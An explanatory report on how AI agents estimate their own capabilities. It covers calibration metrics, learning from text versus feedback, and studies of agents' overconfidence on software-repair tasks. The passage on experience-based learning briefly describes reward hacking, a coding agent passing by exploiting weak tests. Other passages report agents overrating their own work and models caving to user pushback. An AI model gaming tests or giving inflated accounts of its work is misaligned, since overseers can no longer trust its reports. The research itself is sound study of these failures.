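# How AI agents learn what their own actions can and cannot do

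## What it means for an agent to know what it can do

Capability self-knowledge is an agent's accurate estimate of which actions it can take, what those actions cause and how likely they are to succeed. A programmer may ask a coding agent, a program that edits and runs code, whether it can fix a bug in a login service. Someone in a kitchen may ask a robot whether it can lift a full pan of soup off the stove. The correct answer depends on the agent as well as the task, because one agent can fix a bug that another cannot, and a pan that sits firmly in one gripper can slip out of a weaker one. A wrong answer can lead the agent to break code or spill hot soup, or to turn down a job it could have finished.

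### Agents, tools and training

An agent is a system that pursues a task by taking actions and receiving their results. Many recent agents are built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. To let the model do more than write, developers connect it to tools, which are functions outside the model that it can call, such as web search, a code interpreter or a payment service. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the tools and the code that joins them to the model "scaffolding"; other researchers call them a harness. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes working with little to no human oversight in its definition of an agent. Oversight matters a good deal for risk, but an agent under close supervision can be just as right or wrong about its own abilities.

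In pretraining, a model learns to predict a large body of existing text, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the model's internal connections to reduce its errors. Most of that text records what people did and what they found easy or hard. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model acts, a person or a program scores the result, and actions that score well become more likely. For a coding agent, the score often comes from running tests on the code it wrote.

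Interactive feedback is information about the results of actions the agent itself has taken. An agent can get it through reinforcement learning or from an error message in the middle of a job. Another source is an outcome record, a stored list of the agent's attempts and whether each succeeded, if someone gives the agent the record to read.

### Three parts of the knowledge

To know what it can do, an agent must know which actions are available, what each one causes, and how reliably it can perform each one. *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings* (Verma, Karia and Srivastava, 2023) describes all three for a simulated café robot. The robot can pick up an item only if its arm is empty, its battery has charge, and it is in the same place as the item. It ends up holding the item in 70% of attempts, loses its charge in 20%, and changes nothing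 in the remaining 10%. The robot needs to know the possible effects to anticipate losing its charge, and their frequencies to judge how many attempts to plan for.

The same division works for the coding agent. It may or may not have permission to change files in the login service. A change to one file may repair the login and break the password reset. And some proportion of its repairs will pass the tests. (Availability, for a robot, comes close to what psychologists call an affordance, an action that a situation makes possible for a particular agent, given its body, skills or tools.)

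This knowledge differs from several things that resemble it, the first of which is the ability itself. In work by Verma and colleagues, an outside program gave a robot instructions, observed what happened and built a description of the robot's abilities, so the knowledge of what the robot could do was in the program rather than in the robot.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010, revised 2025) treats an ability as a power that relates an agent to an action. In one of its examples, a good golfer misses an easy putt but still has the ability to make it. The philosopher Jaster's "success view" offers one explanation, which is that an agent has an ability if it succeeds in a high enough proportion of the relevant situations in which it intends to act. In another example, a trained tennis player without a racquet has the general ability to serve but not the specific ability,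 because she cannot serve now. A coding agent without network access is in a similar position, and it will overestimate its chances of success if it considers only its general ability.

Knowing how a task is done in general is different from knowing whether one can do it oneself. The encyclopedia describes a retired ski instructor who is no longer physically able to ski but can still teach others. Similarly, a language model can write good instructions for lifting a pan even though it has no arm. Philosophers disagree about whether such know-how is a kind of ability or knowledge of a proposition. On either view, the instructor's self-knowledge is accurate as long as the instructor expects to fall.

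Knowing the relevant facts is not enough either. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the question "do I know the capital of France?" with the question of whether a model can fix a bug through a series of file edits, shell commands and test runs. The first takes only recall, but fixing the bug depends on a chain of steps, any of which may go wrong even when the model knows every fact it needs.

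Finally, some tasks are impossible for any agent. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (Chen, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to recover eleven records when only five ever existed. The paper calls a task feasible if its requirements and the environment allow it to be completed properly, and distinguishes this from success, which also depends on the agent. An agent that declines the eleven-record request has understood the task correctly, but it has not shown that it knows its own limits. Testing that requires feasible tasks on which the agent sometimes fails.

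### The probability of success

These distinctions lead to one quantity, the probability that the attempt succeeds given the task, the situation and this agent:

P(success | task, situation, agent)

"Agent" here means the model together with its harness, the software around it, because the same model can do more or less depending on that software. When Chen and colleagues used an automated search to rewrite the harness without changing the model, the share of feasible terminal tasks that the agent solved rose from 55.8% to 72.1%. Part of the rise may be luck, because the search chose the harness on those same tasks, but an estimate of what the model alone can do would still omit the harness's effect.

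The right answer to whether an agent can do a task is a probability, because agents are erratic. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran every task five times under the same conditions and found that agents able to solve a task often failed to do so consistently. A single run gives only a success or a failure, so researchers have to repeat the attempt to estimate the probability of success. *Blind Spots* (2026), which compares small and large models on terminal tasks, does this and counts runs that end in an error as failures.

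The agent's estimate also depends on the information it has at the time. Kaddour and colleagues define it relative to an "information state", which may hold only the task description or may include a finished repair. (In their setup, a second agent running on the same model makes the estimate, so it is not strictly a self-estimate.) In-advance confidence is the probability of success an agent states before it attempts a task. After-the-fact confidence is the probability it gives that finished work is correct. In one of their examples, the estimate for a bug fix that turned out to be wrong was 72% before any work, 78% partway through and 92% once the repair was complete.

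In-advance confidence helps decide whether to start a task, and after-the-fact confidence helps decide whether to accept the result or send it to a human reviewer. Experiments need to keep the two separate. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) switched off their models' hidden reasoning on short coding tasks, because a model that reasons before it answers can solve the whole task in that reasoning, and its confidence is then no longer in advance. In-advance estimates can also be based on different information. The models in *Blind Spots* received only the task instruction, while those in the study by Kaddour and colleagues could read the code but not run it. A gap between two such studies may therefore reflect what the agents could see rather than how well they judge their own abilities.

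### Measuring confidence

Suppose three agents each state their confidence of success on each of ten tasks before attempting them. All three then succeed on the same four tasks and fail on the other six. Agent A gives 40% for every task. Agent B gives 90% for the four tasks that succeed and 70% for the six that fail. Agent C gives 90% for the same four and 10% for the other six.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
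|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the 4 successes | 40% | 90% | 90% |
| Confidence on the 6 failures | 40% | 70% | 10% |
| Average confidence | 40% | 78% | 42% |
| Overconfidence | 0 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.298 | 0.01 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Overconfidence is the amount by which an agent's average predicted chance of success exceeds its actual success rate. Underestimates on some tasks can cancel overestimates on others. For example, an agent might complete four of ten tasks after predicting a 10% chance of success on each of those four and 60% on each of the six it failed. Its average prediction equals its 40% success rate, so it has no overconfidence by this measure, even though it predicted higher chances of success on the tasks it failed.

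An agent is well calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often it succeeds, so about 70% of the tasks it rates at 70% should succeed. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far the probabilities are from the success rates. To compute it, researchers sort predictions into bins of similar confidence, find the gap between average confidence and success rate in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by its bin's share of the tasks. Agent B has four tasks in the 90% bin, which all succeed, and six in the 70% bin, which all fail, so its ECE is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.46. The result depends on the choice of bins. A single bin from 50% to 100% would hold all ten of Agent B's predictions and lower its ECE to 0.38.

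The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. For Agent A the four successes contribute 0.6² = 0.36 each and the six failures 0.4² = 0.16 each, which averages to 0.24. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that honest estimates score best on average. If the true chance of success is p and the agent states q, the expected score is

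p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Only the first term on the right depends on what the agent states, and it is zero when q equals p. Overstating and understating its ability both worsen the agent's score, so the score can also serve as a training signal.

Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to tasks that succeed than to tasks that fail. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one success and one failure are drawn at random, the success has the higher confidence. AUROC is the fraction of these bets won, with a tie counting as half a win. The ten tasks make 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs. Agents B and C gave the success higher confidence in every pair, so each scores 1. Agent A gave both tasks the same confidence in every pair, so it scores 0.5,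 the same as random guessing.

Agent A is thus perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between tasks. *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on confidence before and after reasoning, reports AUROC alongside other measures because an estimator can be well calibrated on average and still fail to tell successes from failures. Agent B ranks the tasks perfectly, but anyone who believed its 70% confidence would attempt six tasks and fail at all six. AUROC cannot detect this miscalibration because it depends only on the order of the confidences. As *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out, a model that raises every confidence by the same amount keeps the same AUROC.

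The Brier score mixes the two properties, and a decomposition separates them again. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, a review of how psychologists measure people's judgments of their own performance, give it as the variance of the outcomes, plus a calibration term, minus a term called resolution. Resolution grows as an agent sorts successes and failures into different levels of confidence. With four successes in ten the outcome variance is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for all three agents:

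- Agent A: 0.24 + 0 − 0 = 0.24
- Agent B: 0.24 + 0.298 − 0.24 = 0.298
- Agent C: 0.24 + 0.01 − 0.24 = 0.01

Agent B has a slightly worse Brier score than Agent A, but its estimates are much easier to repair. Someone with its outcome record could read "90%" as near-certain success and "70%" as near-certain failure, and these readings would be excellent predictions if the pattern held on new tasks. Relabelling cannot help Agent A, because it gives every task the same number. Fleming and Lau also warn that a single overall rating, such as people's rating of their own memory from 1 to 10, cannot separate the two properties. An agent's general statement that it is good at coding has the same defect.

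Calibration can improve without discrimination improving in real agents too. Rabanser and colleagues measured after-the-fact confidence in 15 models on two sets of tasks. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models on both. Discrimination had generally improved on simulated customer service, but not on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks that require web browsing and work with files. Calibration can also improve when self-knowledge doesn't. For example, an agent that always states 80% confidence becomes well calibrated when its success rate reaches 80%.

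AUROC also needs careful interpretation because it depends on the tasks. If the agent had a true 40% chance of succeeding at each of the ten tasks, its four successes would have been luck, and Agent A's answer would have been the best possible one.

### Text or feedback

An agent might have to learn accurate estimates of this kind from interactive feedback, or it might be able to get them from text. Here, "feedback" means information about the agent's own attempts, and "text" means descriptions of tools, tasks and the experience of others. A record of the agent's own outcomes still counts as feedback when someone pastes it into a prompt.

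The answer may differ between the three parts. A list of tools in the prompt mostly settles which actions are available, and a manual can describe their effects. Reliability looks harder to learn from text, because nobody could have recorded how often a new model in a new harness repairs a login service before it has tried. Text could still help indirectly. Programmers' discussions show which bugs people struggle with. If models struggle with the same ones, an agent that had only read about bugs might rank its tasks well by difficulty but misjudge its overall success rate, much like Agent B.

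Research on learning about other systems gives some reason to favour feedback. Verma and colleagues argue that a learner which only watches an agent can form a wrong model of it, because it cannot test what would have happened otherwise. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, Geng (2025) had language models work out hidden programs, formal languages and equations. The models did better when they could choose inputs and see the outputs than when they only observed examples. When Geng gave one model's queries and results to another model, the comparison showed that part of the benefit came from doing the querying oneself. In both studies, though, the learner was investigating a system other than itself. A language model estimating its own chances of success is in a different position, because it has learned from a great deal of text about similar tasks and may have some access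 to its own internal states.

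## Whether text alone can teach an agent its own abilities

An agent can read a great deal about other agents and still be wrong about itself. The argument that text is not enough runs as follows:

1. Pretraining text records what others did.
2. Whether an attempt succeeds depends on who makes it.
3. A new model's abilities did not exist when people wrote the text.
4. So text cannot fix the model's own success rates.

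The conclusion is too strong, because a language model could estimate its own chances of success from what it has read about similar tasks and earlier models. An insurer can similarly estimate the risk of a driver who has never held a policy from the long records of drivers like them. The conclusion follows only if the new model differs from earlier ones in ways that can't be inferred from the text.

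When Chen and colleagues rewrote the harness around a model, the agent solved more of the same tasks, although the model and its pretraining had not changed. The same pretraining text is therefore compatible with more than one success rate, and the model could not have learned from it which harness it would run in. A description of the harness in the prompt might help, but someone has to build the agent before they can write one.

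### How far success depends on who acts

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured how much models differ from one another on nine tests of behaviour. For each model they took its rates across the parts of a test, such as the subjects of an exam, and checked how well the average of the other models predicted them. If r is that correlation and c is the highest correlation that noise in the measurements allows, the share of the reliable variation that is specific to the model is

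1 − (r / c)²

When the other models predict a model as well as the noise allows, r equals c and the share is zero. The share was about 0.04 on a capability test, where models largely agreed on which subjects were hard, and about 0.97 on tests of whether agents follow a policy while they work.

Which agent is acting therefore makes little difference to how exam subjects rank by difficulty, but a large difference to behaviour over many steps. Neither figure applies directly to a task like bug repair, because both depend on which models were compared, and the policy tests measured behaviour rather than ability. A correlation also doesn't measure the overall level of performance. Two models' scores can be perfectly correlated across subjects while one model averages 40% and the other 90%. Text about earlier models could therefore teach a new model which subjects are harder, yet leave it as badly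 wrong about its overall level as Agent B was.

### Records of people who knew more

Another problem is that text about other people's actions often leaves out what they knew when they acted. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues showed in *Shaking the foundations* (2021) how a model that learns from such records can mistake its own guess for evidence of success. They call this self-delusion and illustrate it with a game.

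One of two boxes holds a prize and the other holds a frog, with equal chances. An expert who knows where the prize is opens the correct box. Suppose a model learns to predict recordings of many rounds, which include the box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. The model correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. As long as the model only watches, its predictions are sound, because whichever box the expert chooses is certain to hold the prize.

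Now the model plays the game itself. It does not know where the prize is, so it imitates the expert by picking each box with probability 1/2. In every recording, the prize was in the box the expert chose, so the model predicts a prize with certainty whichever box it picks. Over many rounds, it would predict success 100% of the time but succeed 50% of the time, an overconfidence of 0.5.

The model has gone wrong by conditioning on its action when it should have treated the action as an intervention. To condition on an action is to use it as evidence about everything connected with it, including its causes. To intervene is to set the action from outside, which cuts it off from its usual causes. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, explain the difference with a lawn sprinkler whose use depends on the season. Someone who sees the sprinkler running learns something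 about the time of year, but someone who switches it on does not. In the game, the expert's choice reveals where the prize is and the model's own choice reveals nothing:

| Where the prize is | Result of opening box 1 | Probability, conditioning on the choice | Probability, intervening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | Prize | 1 | 1/2 |
| Box 2 | Frog | 0 | 1/2 |
| Predicted chance of a prize | | 1 | 1/2 |

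Feedback does not correct the delusion if the agent keeps conditioning on its own choices. Ortega and colleagues also consider a gambling machine with five arms, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm with probability 60% and each of the others with probability 10%. Suppose the model, imitating this expert, pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. The best arm fails 25% of the time and the others 75%, so the failure should cut the odds that arm 3 is best to a third. But a model that conditions on its own pull wrongly counts the pull as evidence too. The expert is six times as likely to pull an arm when it is the best one, so the pull multiplies the odds by six. Together, the two updates double the odds (6 × 1/3 = 2), and the model becomes more convinced that arm 3 is best after losing on it. In the sample runs that Ortega and colleagues print, conditioning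 led to a wrong arm in two runs out of three, while all three runs with intervention ended mostly on the best arm.

Collecting more recordings does not solve the problem. To correct the model, a teacher has to show what the expert would do in the situation the model's actions have led to. A live expert can do that. But a recording in which the expert opens box 1 does not show what the expert would do after opening box 2, and a recording that starts with box 2 may come from a round in which the prize was somewhere else. Ortega and colleagues left learning from recordings alone as an open problem.

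They also note that the problem disappears when nothing hidden influences both the expert's choice and the result, because conditioning and intervening then give the same answer. If each box had a label the model could read, for example, copying the expert would work perfectly. The harm is also small when what the agent can see nearly determines what the expert knew.

Programming has both kinds of case. A programmer who posts a fix online has often run it first, but the post may show only the fix and a sentence saying that it works. A model can write a similar fix and say that it works without having run it. But a coding agent that can read the whole program and its tests has much of the information the programmer had. Most current agents are also trained with reinforcement learning, where, as Ortega and colleagues note, the standard mathematics already treats actions as interventions. Their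 result is a strong objection to an agent that only imitates text, but it doesn't establish how much of the delusion remains after later training.

### What pretraining teaches a model about its answers

The best evidence that text alone can teach a model its own abilities comes from exam questions. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) gave pretrained models multiple-choice questions and measured the probability each model assigned to the letter of each option. The largest model was well calibrated on a wide range of subjects, and calibration generally improved with size. The models had been given no record of their own right and wrong answers. However, the result depended on the question format, as both accuracy and calibration fell when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above".

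Pretraining can produce calibration because it scores the model's own predictions against the text that actually follows. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, put this mathematically. Training minimises the average of −log p̂(x), where p̂(x) is the probability the model gives to a piece of text x. Take all the pieces of text to which the model gives more than some threshold probability. Suppose it gives them 60% of its total probability, though they make up only 50% of real text. Scaling those probabilities down would then reduce the training loss, so training still has an easy improvement to make. Kalai and colleagues show that the gap between the two shares equals the steepness of the loss under such a rescaling, which is zero at a minimum. (This is a weak form of calibration, since it holds at a single threshold.)

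Text gives a model a kind of feedback on its predictions, but not on its actions. This difference doesn't matter for a multiple-choice question, because predicting the letter is the whole attempt. It does matter for a bug repair, because the pretraining text doesn't show whether the model's own edit would have passed the tests. Calibration on exam questions is therefore good evidence that text can teach a model how reliable its recall is, but weaker evidence that text can teach it how reliably it can complete longer tasks.

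A model calibrated in this way can still make many errors. Kalai and colleagues consider facts that follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of little-known people. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, we should expect a pretrained model to give false birthdays at least about 20% of the time. The exact bound is about two percentage points lower for birthdays, given 100 million training examples and perfect calibration in their sense. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items seen only once in a sample to estimate how much of the whole remains unseen. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved an earlier version without prompts or the option of answering "I don't know".

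Training data doesn't contain an agent's success rate on a task that it has never tried. Text can still support a good guess about the part of that rate that models share, because success rates follow patterns. For example, models agree about which subjects are hard. The part that is peculiar to one agent is much harder to learn from text, because it is more like a person's birthday, an arbitrary fact that can't be inferred from other facts.

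A model can also lose calibration after pretraining. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. They argue that confident errors persist partly because of how developers grade models. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", including one that grades software repairs. They propose telling the model a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. At a threshold of 90%, the deduction is nine points, so answering raises the model's expected score only if it is more than 90% likely to be right.

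The damage need not be permanent. Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning from human preferences were badly calibrated, but flattening all their probabilities by one fixed amount largely corrected this on three tests. The information from pretraining was still there, in distorted form. The researchers warned that more intensive training might distort it too much for such a simple fix, and developers now use reinforcement learning far more heavily than they did in 2022.

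### How a model learned the probability that "I know"

A second result from Kadavath and colleagues is evidence for learning from feedback, though people sometimes cite it as evidence that language models know their own limits from text. The researchers trained models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question, before proposing any answer. This report calls that in-advance confidence. The training data recorded the outcomes of the model's own attempts. For each trivia question, the model produced 30 answers, and the researchers marked each as right or wrong. If 20 were right, the question went into the training set 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know".

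The estimates were well calibrated on new trivia questions and had an AUROC of 0.864, but they carried over only partly to other kinds of task. A model trained only on trivia outcomes scored 0.928 on arithmetic, 0.687 on writing short Python functions and 0.606 on completing passages from stories. Its calibration on these unfamiliar tasks was often poor, mostly because it was underconfident. Adding the model's own outcomes on those tasks to its training raised the scores for Python and stories to 0.881 and 0.853.

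Even this feedback may have taught the model mainly how hard questions are in general. To check, Kadavath and colleagues trained two models of the same design on different pretraining text and compared them on questions that only one of them answered correctly. The first model gave an average P(IK) of 46% to questions only it got right and 41% to questions only the other got right. The second model's averages were 48% and 41%. Each model's estimates partly reflected its own abilities, but the difference was only about six points. This is a hard test, since two similar models are likely to disagree mostly on borderline questions. Still, the result suggests that an agent's record of its own outcomes may contain much of the same information as a description of which tasks are hard for everyone.

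### Descriptions written for the agent

Some of the text an agent reads is about the agent itself. A developer usually gives an agent a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that comes before the user's request. The developer often provides manuals for the agent's tools as well. These texts can cover tools too new to appear in the agent's pretraining text.

Such text can sensibly change an agent's estimate of its own abilities. Kadavath and colleagues asked a model which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and it estimated its chance of answering correctly at 18%. When they placed an encyclopedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, the estimate rose to 78%, even though they had trained the model to make these estimates only on questions without accompanying text. The higher estimate was reasonable because the article made the question easier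 to answer. A tool manual could likewise make a task easier and raise the agent's estimate of its chance of success.

Such text can also state how reliable the agent is, but only after someone has run the agent and counted its successes. Blandfort and Pawar tested something similar, using behaviour such as caving in to a user's pushback rather than success at tasks. When models had only a description of the situation, their predictions of their own rates had a correlation of 0.04 with what they did. The correlation rose slightly, to 0.19, when they had a record of their own measured behaviour in other conditions. An outside model that read the same record reached 0.28, so the models had no advantage in reading their own records.

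### Self-descriptions that go out of date

If a model's estimate of its own abilities comes from old text, it should lag behind what the model can do. The clearest measurements are of working time, which depends on the model, its hardware and how busy the servers are. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked models how long they would take over 68 tasks, such as writing a short program or a summary, and then timed them. The tasks took between 1 and 90 seconds. GPT-5's typical estimate was about six times too long and GPT-4o's about three and a half times. Garikaparthi's explanation is that models are trained on text about how long such work takes people but have no access to their own speed.

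The models also seem to have used difficulty as a stand-in for time. In 11 pairs of tasks, the task labeled harder finished sooner. GPT-5 correctly identified the slower task in only two of these pairs, which is worse than chance. A model relying on general knowledge about tasks would be expected to make this error, since harder work usually takes people longer.

Newer agents are better at forecasting how long their tasks will take. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) compared forecasts with actual running times on 222 tasks, many of them long programming or computer-use jobs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol still overestimated by a factor of about three on average. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 overestimated by factors of only 1.4 and 1.3, though a typical single forecast from either was too high or too low by a factor of more than 2.5. Forecasts from all three rose roughly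 in proportion to the real times, so dividing Sol's forecasts by three would remove much of its error. People, by contrast, tend to underestimate how long their own tasks will take.

These agents predicted shorter times for themselves than for people, so they were not simply quoting human times. In a preliminary study with Sol and an earlier model, Fable 5, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked each agent how long a task would take it and how long it would take a skilled professional. Fable's estimate for the professional was about four times its estimate for itself, and Sol's was about three times. For rebuilding LuaJIT, a program that runs Lua code, Fable predicted 480 minutes for itself and 240,000 for a person. Models have evidently learned that AI agents work faster than people. The experiments do not show whether their remaining overestimates come from adjusting human times too little,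 from text about slower models, or from something else.

Another preliminary study shows how a fixed belief can look like self-knowledge. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both forecast that rebuilding most programs would take them roughly an hour and a half. Opus appeared well calibrated only because its average time, 85 minutes, happened to match that belief. GPT-5.5 took 17.5 minutes, and its forecasts were about four times too long. In later tests with newer models, documentation and a chance to explore the program beforehand did not consistently improve the forecasts, and Sol's forecasts became longer.

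Sol was much better at estimating how long a task took after finishing it, as long as it had evidence of time. When it had a transcript of its own run, its estimates were typically within 7% of the real duration. When the researchers removed timestamps and other clues, its estimates were typically off by more than a factor of five. Agents cannot sense elapsed time, but when a tool reported it to them, their estimates were almost exact. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko leave to future work whether knowing its own speed would also improve an agent's forecasts.

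There is little evidence that new models underrate their abilities, as opposed to their speed. After rebuilding programs, Anthropic's Opus 5 usually scored its own work more than ten points too low, and gave itself 86% for two runs that earned 99.5% and 96.7%. But Sol consistently overrated its work on the same tasks. Outdated text about AI would not by itself explain why two models of similar age err in opposite directions.

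Training can also make a self-description out of date. Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models became better at predicting the behaviour covered by the records, but the training also changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described the models as they were before training.

### The case for learning from experience

Some researchers conclude that agents should learn mainly by acting. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, the reinforcement learning researchers Silver and Sutton (2025) predict that the dominant source of improvement in AI will become experience, meaning data that an agent generates by interacting with its environment. They want rewards to come from measured outcomes, such as an exam result or a heart rate, instead of from an expert's opinion of an action before its consequences are known. They argue that an agent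 without such feedback from the world becomes an "echo chamber of existing human knowledge". They give the example of an agent trained on the thinking of 300 years ago, which would reason about physics in Newton's terms and could move beyond them only by testing them against the world.

Silver and Sutton are mainly concerned with discovery, but their argument applies at least as well to an agent's knowledge of itself. No one knows a new agent's success rates until someone tries the agent out, whereas people already know a lot about physics, even if some of it may be wrong. They also propose that an agent keep a model of the world that predicts what its actions will cause, and correct it as results come in. Such a model would cover what the actions do as well as how reliably they work.

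They do not dismiss text altogether. They note in a footnote that experience and human data are not exact opposites, since a dog learns entirely from experience and much of that experience is of people. The mathematics program AlphaProof, one of their main examples, started from about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million of its own.

Critics think the essay still gives language too small a part. *Experience Is More Than Reward*, published on a personal website, agrees that agents need contact with the world but objects that an account based on reward omits learning from others through language. This matters for an agent's knowledge of itself, because being told that a server deletes files without warning is better than finding out by experience. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, an online discussion of an interview with Sutton, one participant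 objected that his claim that there is no evidence for learning by imitation makes sense only within his own theory.

Other critics worry about the rewards. The blog post *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* rejects the suggestion that there is a straightforward way to make such agents follow human wishes. A reader pointed out in a comment on the post that reinforcement learning had its great successes in games, where an agent can score well almost only by playing well. Elsewhere, agents can find ways to earn the reward without doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking. A coding agent rewarded for passing tests may learn very accurately how often it passes them, but if it can pass by exploiting a weak test, that figure will overstate how often it repairs the login service.

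## How well language model agents predict their own success

Researchers have mostly studied agents' forecasts of their own success on programming tasks, where a set of tests determines whether the code works. The agents are nearly always overconfident. Their ability to predict which tasks they will succeed at ranges from almost nonexistent to good, depending on the model, the kind of task and when they are asked.

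### Forecasts for short programs

Barkan and colleagues ran a simple version of the test in 2025 with 1,140 Python tasks from BigCodeBench, a benchmark in which a model writes a single function from a description. They asked models from three families (OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama) how likely they were to solve each task in one attempt, and separately had them write the code. The newest models tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers warned the models in the prompt that failing after a confident prediction would be "a very costly mistake".

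Every model still predicted a higher success rate than it achieved, though most ranked the tasks better than chance. The researchers then ordered the models in each family by general capability, measured as an average score on four benchmarks. Among the Claude models, each more capable model was less overconfident than the one before it, and AUROC tended to rise with capability, though most Claude models had a lower AUROC than several GPT and Llama models. The GPT and Llama families showed no trend in either measure.

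The more capable GPT and Llama models were no less overconfident than the less capable ones, so their predicted success rates must have risen about as much as their actual ones. Models can evidently become more capable without getting better at predicting their own success, although the Claude models improved at both. The experiment tested models only with hidden reasoning switched off, but people usually run the newer ones with it on.

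### Forecasts for longer repairs

People now give agents much larger jobs than writing one function. In February 2026 Kaddour and colleagues published a test on 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems whose solutions change an average of 107 lines across about four files. One agent attempted each task, and a second agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success at several points. The table gives the average estimate at each point, with the AUROC in brackets.

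| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Before the work | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
| Halfway | 63% (0.51) | 80% (0.64) | 37% (0.52) |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
| After the work | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
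| After the work, when told to look for bugs | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |

After the repairs, each model's estimate was at least twice its actual success rate. Gemini's forecasts before the repairs averaged 99%, so they could barely distinguish one task from another. Consulting all three models would have helped little, because they agreed beforehand on whether a repair would pass for 87% of the tasks but were right on only 13% of those tasks.

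*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents' stated confidence exceeded their success rates under three different ways of asking. It proposes one explanation for such overconfidence, which is that agents tend to justify what they have already done. This can't be the whole explanation, because the models in the table were overconfident before they had done any work to justify.

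Favouritism towards a model's own work does not explain its overconfidence. On 25 tasks, Kaddour and colleagues had GPT and Gemini review their own and each other's repairs. GPT estimated a 74% chance of success for its own repairs and 51% for Gemini's, while Gemini estimated 72% for its own and 91% for GPT's. Both reviewers rated GPT's repairs higher, and these did pass more often in the main experiment. However, they greatly overestimated the success of both models' repairs.

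### Whether seeing the result helps

In all three models, forecasts made before the work separated successes from failures slightly better than reviews made after it, even though the reviewer could read the finished repair and the forecaster had seen only the problem. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible repair distracts the reviewer from how difficult the task was. One task was to add a new dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. Beforehand, the agent gave a 45% chance of success because the task required knowing the exact name of an option in the underlying browser engine. After reading a neat-looking repair that in fact failed, it gave 82%.

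The evidence for a general pattern is weak, however. The 95% confidence interval for GPT's AUROC ran from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it. For Claude, the intervals were 0.49 to 0.78 and 0.42 to 0.67. The before and after intervals overlap heavily, and none of the differences is statistically significant. The agreement between the three models adds a little evidence, but three models would agree by chance a quarter of the time.

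Other experiments found the opposite. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that agents' confidence predicted failure poorly early in long tasks but much better just before the end. How well an agent can judge its finished work probably depends on whether failure leaves visible traces. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) reports AUROCs between 0.85 and 0.94 for four models judging their completed attempts at ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. On AppWorld, where agents operate simulated phone apps and a failed attempt can look successful, the AUROCs ranged from 0.58 to 0.83. A wrong repair to a large program may also look successful until someone runs the hidden tests.

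### Confidence during the work

An agent that noticed trouble partway through a task could stop early or call for help. Barkan and colleagues tested whether agents notice such trouble, using 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an older and generally easier set of software repairs. They tested ten models, counting GPT-5.1 with reasoning on and off as two. Each model could make up to 70 tool calls per task and had to re-estimate its chance of success after each one. The researchers told the models they would be judged on the accuracy of these estimates, not on whether they fixed the bug.

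Most models' estimates did not improve as they gained experience with each task, although the researchers had expected them to. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten models at the tasks, became substantially less overconfident.

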